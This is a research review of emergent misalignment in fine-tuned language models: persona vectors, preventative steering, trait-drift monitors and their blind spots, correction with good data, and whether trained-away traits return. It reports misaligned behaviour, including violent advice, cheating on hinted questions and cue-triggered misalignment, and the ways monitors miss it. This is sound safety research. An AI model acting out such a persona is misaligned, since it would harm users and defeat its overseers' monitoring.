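Lambert describes projecting the activation at the last token of the prompt onto a persona vector, which predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait before the model starts writing it. A high projection may come from the prompt rather than from training, so tracking the effect of training requires using the same prompts each time.

The vector can also screen training data. If the answer in a training example lies much further along the "evil" direction than the model's own answers do, the example will probably push the model that way, even if an ordinary content filter does not flag it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), data written in an evil character shifted models further along the evil direction than incorrect advice did, and made them express the trait more strongly. This shows that the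 shift and the behaviour go together, but because the comparison appears to use activations from the fine-tuned models, it does not show that the behaviour could have been predicted before training.

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning so that training doesn't push the model toward the trait. Suppose a model's reading along a sycophancy direction is 1 and fitting the training data requires a reading of 5. Ordinary training raises the reading by 4. If the researcher instead adds 4 to the activations along that direction throughout training, the reading is already 5 and the loss doesn't push it higher. When the researcher removes the addition afterwards, the reading returns to 1.

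Preventative steering prevents only part of the change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, this raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy scores still reached 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, and hallucination scores were 70–95%.

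The extracted vector may differ from the shift that training would make. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted vectors with shifts trained for the same behaviours. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the trained shifts scored 0.68 and the best extracted vectors 0.17. The two were almost equal for writing in bullet points, but for talking like a pirate the extracted vectors did no better than the unmodified model. Because both methods shift the activations, the gap suggests that extraction often finds a poor direction even where a good one exists. Most of these behaviours are styles or text transformations, so the gap may be smaller for traits such as malice.

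Preventative steering also changed refusal, which Tang and colleagues had not targeted, so a persona vector's name does not fully describe what it does during training. Fine-tuning on hallucination data had left the models complying with 61–91% of harmful requests on one standard test. The strongest steering cut this to 22% in Llama and to 4% and 6% in the two Qwen models. Most of the improvement came at moderate strengths, where the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and on another test it raised Qwen2.5-14B's unsafe compliance from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so they would not have revealed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drops of 39 to 85 points in harmful compliance are too large to dismiss as noise.

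### One dominant axis

A single vector can also miss changes in other traits. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They computed each trait's direction as a difference of means from ten contrasting system prompts, each paired with 30 questions. They fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured its drift along all seven directions.

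The paper's main analysis covers 48 calibration runs, one for each combination of four models, four datasets and three random seeds. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliant answers to harmful requests. Each run ends at a point with seven coordinates, one per trait. A single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation between these points. Moving along it mainly means becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

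Overlap between the trait directions could produce such an axis alone. If harmlessness and helpfulness point in similar directions, drift along one will also be measured as drift along the other. Nghiem and colleagues corrected for the overlap and still found an axis that accounted for 67–98% of the variation, depending on the model. When they analysed the raw activations without using the seven directions, the largest component accounted for 37–78% of the variation and the top five together for at least 97%. Fine-tuning therefore moved these models in a few directions, though not always mainly in one.

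This axis is not specific to misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless maths and on bad medical advice moved the model in nearly the same direction, and only the size of the shift differed. In Mistral and Qwen, the direction also differed somewhat. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned for a different trait. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive similarity, even when the traits were opposites, and one shared "fine-tuned" axis accounted for about half the length of each shift. These copies started from a model without chat training, so part of the shared shift may come from learning to answer questions at all.

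The size of the drift also does not always match how often a model gives misaligned answers. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation 29% of the time. A more careful comparison used training data with dangerous and safe answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones but led to no misaligned answers, whereas 22% of answers were misaligned after the dangerous training. A large drift is therefore hard to interpret without a harmless control like this one.

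### Drift as an alarm

The full seven-trait profile separates such cases much better. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate a model's rate of misaligned answers from this profile. They tested it on 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from three new datasets and compared it with monitors that used other measurements. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its true rate of misaligned answers exceeded 6%, which 217 did.

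| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along all seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along the main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters. But the seven-trait monitor gave little advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour changed in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require the model to write answers or a judge to grade them.

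With full fine-tuning, the models moved in much the same direction as with LoRA, but the drift reached its full size within ten steps instead of about 60. After that, its size no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning.

The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in models that were misaligned at the start. Drift measures change since the start of training, so a model that begins malicious and stays malicious shows none. Recalibrating the monitor didn't solve the problem. With the danger threshold at 20%, for example, it still missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones. This seriously limits its use for studying correction, which always starts from a misaligned model.

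### The training objective

The training objective also affects persona drift. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey et al., 2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks with the same LoRA settings. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour a good answer over a bad one, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines this with imitation. KL-regularised training penalises departures from the original model's output probabilities. Conditional training adds a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour to each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request.

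Vennemeyer and colleagues measured "persona drift" as a change in how often a model chose questionnaire answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, not as a change in its activations. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. At that point, supervised fine-tuning had increased such answers the most, and DPO had also clearly increased them. ORPO and KL-regularised training caused virtually no drift at any stage. The evidence on inoculation prompting is unclear, because the researchers describe it in one place as no better than supervised fine-tuning and in another as reducing the drift.

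The KL-regularised result is unsurprising, since the penalty keeps the model's outputs close to where they started. The ORPO result is harder to explain. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that imitation anchors the model while the comparison with unsafe answers keeps good and bad behaviour apart. But imitation alone produced the most drift, and models trained with DPO drifted even though it also uses unsafe answers as examples to avoid, so neither was enough by itself. ORPO may also have changed the model less overall. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO-trained model solved 60% of maths problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting. Without activation measurements, we can't tell whether ORPO and the KL penalty prevented an internal shift or only kept it from showing in the questionnaire answers.

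### Has the direction itself survived?

Persona drift should be easier to reverse if training moves the model along an existing direction and leaves the direction intact. *Where is the Mind?* describes fine-tuning this way. Training can have the same effect as adding a constant vector to the residual stream, and if that vector points along an existing persona direction, it brings out behaviour the model could already produce. On this account, a model trained on insecure code turns malicious because a general shift in persona is an easier way to fit the data than learning the narrow habit of writing insecure code.

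Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether an honesty direction survives misalignment. They computed it from the aligned version of Llama-3.3-70B, using 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a user asks about it. Their steering method changes a token's activation only if its reading along the direction is below a threshold m, and then moves the reading to a target s:

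h′ = h + (s − d·h)d, if d·h < m

A variant reflects the reading across the threshold instead, so the lowest readings move furthest.

Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The direction found before fine-tuning still worked almost as well. Steering to the target raised the MASK score to 79.4%, compared with 81.2% in the aligned model, and the variant raised it to 74.6%, compared with 75.5%.

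Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, but they infer this from the success of steering and report no angle. If the direction had rotated by 45 degrees, steering along the old one would keep 71% of its strength along the new one, and at 60 degrees it would keep half. Their usual target for honesty in this model was also extreme, 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reading, so steering would probably still work with less strength. Its success makes a near-complete rotation unlikely, but a moderate one would be hard to detect by steering.

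The result also doesn't establish that the financial training moved the model along the honesty direction, since Herbster and colleagues don't report how far the model moved along it. Steering raised honesty well above its original level, so it did more than reverse any loss from the training. After steering, 21–24% of answers were still misaligned, which suggests that much of the misalignment did not depend on this direction.

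There is little direct evidence on whether trait directions rotate during fine-tuning. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), persona vectors change during pretraining and then stabilise, so fine-tuning probably starts from fairly stable directions. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their map of 53 traits would still hold after fine-tuning.

Comparing whole activations is not enough to tell whether a model has moved along a trait direction, because a large component that stays the same can hide a change in a small one. This could have happened in Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after training kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, while the similarity of their sparse-autoencoder features fell as low as 0.56. Sparse features might exaggerate the change,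 though, because a small shift can switch a feature on or off.

### What drift implies for reversal

If fine-tuning has only added a constant amount along an unchanged direction, corrective training should only need to learn the opposite shift, and bad training should be able to undo that just as easily. But if fine-tuning has also altered the later layers that turn a high "evil" reading into malicious answers, reversing the shift will leave part of the trait in place.

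The size of the drift doesn't indicate how much training the reversal would take. That depends on the curvature, which drift does not measure.

Even if the measured drift returns to zero, that doesn't prove the trait is gone. Suppose that bad training added 4 along the trait direction in layer 10, and corrective training then subtracted 4 in layer 12. Measured after layer 12, the drift would be zero, although both changes would still be in the weights. As with the medical patch in the toy model, harmless training that gradually undid the correction would let the trait return.

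## How few examples remove a misaligned persona?

To measure directly how much training it takes to reverse a shift in persona, Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned, then trained it on good data and tested it every few steps. They also tracked the "toxic persona" direction while the model recovered.

### Ten features that steer malice

They found that direction with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on any one token. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the original model along each of the top 1,000. Ten features stood out because they produced misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Subtracting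 these features made misaligned models behave better.

The toxic persona was the strongest of the ten features. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical bad advice and comic dialogue. The ten don't all produce the same misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering it toward a satire feature did make it less accurate. A correction that works on one kind of misbehaviour may therefore not fix another.

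Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona feature. They steered the original GPT-4o along this feature and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model predicts the example answers better. The loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good-advice one. Training on bad advice therefore directly favors strengthening the feature, whatever the topic. Training on good advice should favor weakening it, but this is an inference, because the test used the original model and not a misaligned one.

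### Thirty-five steps of good data

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code in batches of four examples. After 35 steps, only one of its answers (0.1%) counted as misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. The paper gives the number of secure examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 batches of four would make 140. Any of these is 2–3% of the number of examples that had misaligned the model.

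Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. Health advice has nothing to do with code, so the model can't have recovered just by unlearning how to write insecure programs. Something that affects answers on many topics must have changed.

Recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined during training on secure code, but some took much longer than 35 steps and a few were still above normal after 180. The model corrected with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. In the model corrected with health advice, the toxic persona became less active but did not return to its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different topic mainly suppresses the misalignment, while training on the original topic comes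 closer to reversing it.

In another experiment, which helps to interpret the leftover activity, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data, each with 6,000 examples. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only once the data contained about 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. The feature can therefore be partly active without affecting the answers to the test questions, and a model that looks almost fully corrected may still be in that state. In the earlier toy model, this would correspond to a shared cause that remains after the visible trait has gone.

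### When the good answers are longer

Wang and colleagues corrected their model once and did not try to misalign it again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between bad and good training data. Some runs went from bad to good and back to bad, and others started with good data. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained both a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 adapter that covered all the usual weight matrices. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on eight ordinary questions, with 50 answers to each.

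At first the results were even more striking than those for GPT-4o. Misalignment dropped sharply within five steps of good training, or 40 examples. The correction also seemed to make the model resistant to bad training, since it stayed aligned when that training resumed.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the corrected model could become misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They report that the apparent rapid re-alignment largely disappeared. It's unclear how much re-alignment slowed, because they still describe the matched runs as re-aligning soon after the change.

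Rao and colleagues don't explain how length could have this effect. The model may have learned to use length as a cue. If every careful answer is long and every reckless one is short, a second round of bad training might make the model reckless only when it answers briefly. It would still look aligned on any test question it answered at length.

Models do pick up cues of this kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

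The length problem rules out any claim that a brief correction protects a model against later bad training. It also makes "40 examples" a poor measure of how easily a persona goes away, since that count depended on length, which has nothing to do with values. The problem weakens the GPT-4o result less, because Wang and colleagues never claimed such protection and used a different model and different data. GPT-4o wrote both the secure and the insecure code for the same programming tasks, so the lengths may have been similar, but the researchers don't report matching them. Health advice differs from code in format as well as content, so the change of format could have contributed to that correction.

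Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment in the weights. Earlier work had reported that the LoRA adapter's direction of change turns abruptly around the time a model becomes misaligned. Rao's team saw such a turn at about step 200 of the first bad phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases. This weakens the case for a sudden switch in the weights, but it has little bearing on the toxic persona, which is a direction in the activations.

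### A correction with matched lengths

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) provides the control needed to address this dispute. Epifano misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, again using a rank-1 adapter. He then trained it for 107 more steps on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds. Answers were of similar length across the three kinds. The table gives averages over three runs. Quality is a judge's score from 0 to 100 for answers to new medical questions.

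| Further training | Misaligned answers (%) | Quality of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9 | 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5 | 73 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4 | 75 |

Correct medical advice nearly eliminated misaligned answers to general questions in the same model that Rao and colleagues used, and the length of the answers can't explain its advantage over ordinary chat. It made no difference whether the model saw corrections of the specific bad advice it had learned. But Epifano used 1,712 examples, more than ten times as many as Wang and colleagues needed, and doesn't report how far misalignment had fallen after the first 40 or 120. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a few dozen examples would be enough.

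Training on ordinary chat also cut misalignment by almost half. When an experiment compares a corrected model only with its misaligned starting point, much of the improvement might therefore come from further training of any harmless kind.

### Misalignment that arrives late, or not at all

All these results come from models that became misaligned, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that many models don't. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, as a control, trained the same models on secure code. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as one about what to do after a betrayal. For that sentence, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with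 a gun.

GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one. Larger models tended to be more severely misaligned (correlation 0.67), but this correlation depends heavily on the few largest models. A fast correction of GPT-4o after training on insecure code may therefore be weak evidence about smaller models, which may have no misalignment to correct.

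Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models throughout training and looked for the latest point at which a model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than its control. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping at that point avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach. In one run, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, before its answers deteriorated. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training early, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of its misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

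Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of safety, because the trait may already be present at a level too low for the test to detect. The toxic persona's early rise in GPT-4o is one reason to suspect this. Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with hostile prompts are another. Under these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version, although the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 declined about as much as its secure-code control.

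Whether early stopping works also depends on the training data. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 open models, and stopping early never prevented the misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill. Giving reckless health advice is close to what the alignment test measures, which explains this result and also why Rao and Epifano could misalign a 14-billion-parameter model with financial or medical advice when insecure code had no consistent effect on models of similar size.

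*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found a smaller gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. In most runs, misalignment grew steadily as the loss on the narrow training data fell. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on risky financial advice, changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a run that learned the task equally well and stayed much better aligned. So "overtraining" describes only some cases of emergent misalignment, mainly those involving code.

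### Why is the correction so quick?

A shared persona direction best explains why correcting a model on one topic also works on others. Training on good advice about any topic weakens the toxic persona, which changes answers on every topic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions for training questions and unrelated test questions, as we would expect if the topics shared a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly malicious, but that the broad solution is more stable and more efficient. Training would then tend to produce a shared cause of harmful answers, which later correction can reverse.

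A shared direction could also explain why a correction needs so few different examples. *Safety at One Shot*, by Zhang and colleagues, found that for refusal, the weight update computed from one safety example closely resembled the average update over a whole batch. If the same is true of personas, the 120 examples of secure code all push the model in much the same way, and a thousand more would add little. Nobody has made this comparison for a misaligned persona.

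Epifano's other experiments suggest that the assistant's manner matters as well as the accuracy of its answers. Before any misalignment training, he replaced a quarter of the bad medical advice with answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and home repair. When people had written the replacement answers, 26.3% of the model's later answers were misaligned, about the same as when he removed the bad advice and added nothing. When an AI model had rewritten the answers to the same questions, 21.8% were misaligned. Telling the AI writer to be especially careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference. The text may restore the persona of an ordinary AI assistant simply by sounding like one. But the human answers may have differed in other ways, and one of the three judges did not find a clear difference between the two results.

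Misalignment is probably quick to remove partly because the bad training was short and recent. In *emergent misalignment and realignment* (2025), an early experiment, Tennant, Timm and colleagues corrected a small misaligned model with optimistic questions and answers about AI. A reader objected that any further training might make the model forget the bad data. Epifano's result with ordinary chat partly supports this objection. So does *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which found that several kinds of harmless training reversed misalignment about equally well, although they differed in how well they prevented it. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why ordinary chat left six times as much misalignment as correct medical advice in Epifano's experiment.

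The correction may also be quick because it is shallow, changing what the model usually does but leaving much of the bad training in place. The remaining toxic-persona activity and insecure coding fit this view, and Dubiński and colleagues tested it more directly. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On ordinary questions, the final model gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time or less. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

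That remainder is small, and far more misalignment stayed hidden when the good data was mixed in with the bad instead of following it. With 90% insecure code and 10% chat, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but reached 25% with the coding prompt. So training on good data afterwards does more than hide the trait behind a cue, at least with 10,000 examples. Wang and colleagues probably left more of the trait behind with their 120 examples, but they didn't test the corrected model with prompts resembling its bad training data. Whatever remains could also help the trait return faster.

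A model's description of itself recovers too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated themselves as more harmful after the fine-tuning that misaligned them, and as less harmful after re-alignment. This suggests that re-alignment affects more than the answers to the usual test questions, but a self-rating is also model output, so it can't show whether the persona was removed or only suppressed.

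The explanations are compatible, and the evidence supports some of each. The shared direction explains why the correction is broad, the recency of the bad training explains some of its speed, and the remaining misalignment shows that the correction is partly shallow. To separate the first two explanations, researchers could vary how long the bad training lasts before they correct it. If the correction is quick because the shared direction is steep, recovery is exponential, and a shift twice as large should take only slightly longer to undo. If it is quick only because the bad training was brief, a much longer bad run should need a much longer correction. Wang, Rao and Epifano each report corrections after bad runs of only one length.

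## Does a trait that was trained away come back faster?

A model that has had a bad trait trained away can answer every test question well and still keep some effects of the original training. One way to check is to train the trait into both this model and one that never had it. If the two behaved alike beforehand but the first learns the trait in fewer steps, some effect of its earlier training has probably survived.

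### What the speed of return can reveal

Suppose the corrected model and the comparison model both start out giving misaligned answers 1% of the time. If the corrected model reaches 20% after 50 steps on the same bad data and the other takes 200, the corrected model is four times as fast. If it had started at 10%, much of its lead would have come from the higher starting rate. The data also have to match, because an unrelated difference can determine the result, as answer length did when Rao and colleagues alternated bad and good training.

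A toy model with two parts shows how hidden remains could speed up relearning. Let

strength of the trait = r × g

where r is how well the model represents whatever the trait responds to, and g is how strongly it turns that into behaviour. Training that pushes the strength up changes r at rate g and g at rate r, so the strength grows at rate r² + g². If a correction cut g from 1 to 0 and left r at 1, the trait no longer shows, but retraining brings it back at an initial rate of 1. In a model that never had the trait, r might be 0.1 and g might be 0. The trait doesn't show there either, and its strength grows at an initial rate of only 0.01. Refusal may work like this, since models can still recognise harm after they stop refusing.

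The surviving parts of a trait don't always speed up relearning. In the earlier toy model of shared and local causes, a medical patch masked a shared cause that had survived. Because the patch and the shared cause add instead of multiplying, retraining on medicine takes as many steps as it would if both were zero. So although a fast return is evidence that part of the trait survived, a return at normal speed doesn't rule that out.

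### Rehearsal priming

Huang and colleagues tested this directly on pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B that had some basic training in following instructions. The first stage taught a behaviour, the second taught its opposite, and the third repeated the first. They trained all the weights, using 8,192 examples for each stage.

The experiments used three kinds of data. For sentiment, the models learned to write positive film reviews, then negative ones, then positive ones again, and other runs reversed the order. For safety, they learned to give safe answers to harmful requests, then unsafe answers, then safe ones again. For emergent misalignment, they learned to give bad advice, then correct advice, then bad advice again. The safety runs excluded Qwen because its pretrained version already showed signs of safety training.

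The first stage lasted between 128 and 1,024 steps. During the second, the researchers looked for the step at which each model's behaviour had returned to what it was before the first stage. They checked every 128 steps, then checked every step in the likely range, and started the third stage from the best match. Safety and sentiment scores had to match to within half a percentage point. For misalignment they allowed 3 points, because that test has only 44 prompts.

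The longer the first stage of bad training, the faster models relearned the behaviour in the third stage, after correction in the second. This held for every dataset and model tested, but the paper shows the speed-up only as learning curves and doesn't put a number on it. It also reports that a few steps of bad training were enough to make corrected models fully misaligned again. The length of the first stage had little effect on the second, in which behaviour quickly returned to its starting level in every run.

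Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for how the share of answers that show the behaviour, S, changes during training. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single word and learning one word does not affect the others directly,

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × [p·(q⁺ − q⁻) − S‖q⁺‖² + (1 − S)‖q⁻‖²]

Here q⁺ is the model's probability distribution over the words that show the behaviour, q⁻ is its distribution over all other words, and p is the frequency of each word in the training data. The first term in the brackets is the pull of the data. The other two make up what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, which pushes against whichever behaviour the model concentrates on.

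Suppose two models each refuse half of all harmful requests, and a refusal can open with any of four words. The first model uses the four words equally often. The second was once trained on refusals that always opened with "Sorry", and it still opens 75% of its refusals that way. When the models comply, both open with one of four other words, each equally often. If both are now trained on refusals that open with "Sorry", the bracketed term is 0.25 for the first model and 0.58 for the second, so the second learns to refuse more than twice as fast from the same starting rate.

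The second model retains only a preference for a certain wording and is no more likely to refuse than the first model. In the real experiments, the third stage used the same kind of data as the first stage, so a faster return could also come from familiar phrasing. Retraining on differently worded examples of the same trait would help show whether the trait itself had survived or only a preference for the wording.

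Huang and colleagues also checked what remained in Gemma after its behaviour had returned to the starting level, by measuring the probability the model assigned to the text from the first stage. The table shows their log-probabilities converted to a typical probability per token, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| First-stage data | Starting model | After 128 steps | After 256 | After 512 | After 1,024 |
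|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| Bad advice | 9.8 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| Positive reviews | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Negative reviews | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Most of the increase over the starting model appeared after the shortest first stage. But the starting model had been through neither stage, and training on negative film reviews probably makes positive ones more predictable too. In a fairer comparison, between first stages of different lengths, the remainder grew clearly for safe answers and very little for reviews, and did not grow steadily for bad advice. The evidence for a growing remainder is therefore weakest for emergent misalignment, the behaviour most like a persona.

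The formula also predicts that a behaviour learned in only a few wordings is easier to lose, because ‖q⁺‖² is larger when the probability is concentrated. Huang and colleagues taught models to refuse with one fixed sentence, with ten sentences, with ordinary varied answers, or with answers in ten styles. The models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training data were ordinary instructions. Narrowness in wording is different from narrowness in activations, since a trait that lies along a single direction can still be expressed in thousands of different phrases.

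### Does the advantage last?

Huang and colleagues ended the second stage as soon as the behaviour had returned to its starting level. Luo and colleagues ran theirs for much longer, using the small networks that had learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text with half its rules deleted. At many points during this stage, they went back to training on the full grammar and counted the steps until the network used deleted rules 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected under the full grammar. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights.

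The grammar has four levels, from pairs of neighbouring tokens up to the whole sequence. After the network had stopped using the deleted rules, but before its representations of them had decayed, it relearned the upper three levels faster than a new, randomly initialised network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. After the longest training, it relearned only the top level faster than a new network, and the other three more slowly. It never relearned the lowest level faster, because a new network learns that level in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo its suppression of it.

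Comparing the fine-tuned network with one that has random weights may overstate how much it retained of the deleted rules, because it still knows the other half of the grammar, which might help it learn any rule of the same type. But it kept that knowledge to the end, while most of its advantage disappeared, so that knowledge can't explain the whole advantage. The decay of the representations more likely explains the loss, though not all of it. Relearning had already begun to slow while the representations were intact, because continued training kept making the deleted rules less probable. These relearning times come from a single run.

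Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decay of the representations to noise. The Adam optimiser takes steps of roughly equal size, set by the learning rate η, so t steps cover a distance of about ηt if they all point the same way but only about η√t if they point in random directions. Cutting η to a tenth should therefore make a change take 10 times as many steps if the steps are consistent and 100 times as many if they are random. In tests with three learning rates, the disappearance of the behaviour matched the prediction for consistent steps, and the decay of the representations matched the prediction for random ones. The decay also did not slow when they changed the loss function so that it stopped pushing down rules that were already improbable.

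They could also control how long the representations lasted. Pulling the weights back towards their original values preserved them, although the network still hardly used the deleted rules. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, destroyed the representations sooner if it was strong enough. Neither changed how fast the behaviour initially disappeared, so two networks that stopped using the rules at the same time could differ greatly in what they retained.

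A larger network that had learned English and French showed a similar pattern. When training continued on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. If French text returned soon afterward, the network recovered its French immediately, but once its representations of French had started to decay, it relearned the language much less readily. Luo and colleagues suggest that large language models whose suppressed abilities reappear under the right prompt are still in the early phase, before this decay. If so, the quick corrections of misaligned models described earlier would leave most of the representations behind the misalignment intact.

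### Suppression that lasts

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compare how well several corrections hold up when training continues. They gave models one of two behaviours. The first, which has a narrow trigger, is cheating on multiple-choice questions only when the prompt hints at a wrong answer. The second has a broad trigger. After training on insecure code, gpt-oss-20b gave misaligned answers to all kinds of open questions 29.5% of the time.

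To suppress cheating, the researchers trained on 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The broad behaviour isn't tied to one kind of question, so most corrections for it used 500 general questions with safe answers. The researchers then tried to bring each behaviour back by training on either the kind of data that had produced it or 6,000 harmless reasoning examples.

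Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common version, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once a model almost always behaves well, its answers all score about the same, so it learns nothing from them. The model might still continue badly if something made it start an answer badly, but it rarely starts that way during training.

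PEARL deliberately starts the model partway through a bad answer. It first collects bad answers from the misaligned model. During training, it cuts one off at a random point within the first 256 tokens and has the current model continue from there. Only the continuation earns a reward. If four continuations score −1, −1, −1 and +1, their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.87. The successful one then gets a weight of 1.5/0.87 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so the model learns to recover from a bad start. The model also writes some answers from scratch, as in GRPO.

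The table shows the percentage of gpt-oss-20b's answers that were misaligned after each correction and then after renewed training on insecure code. GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of supervised training.

| Correction | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Learning to recognise its own text | 5.2 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 25.7 |
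| Secure code | 4.6 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
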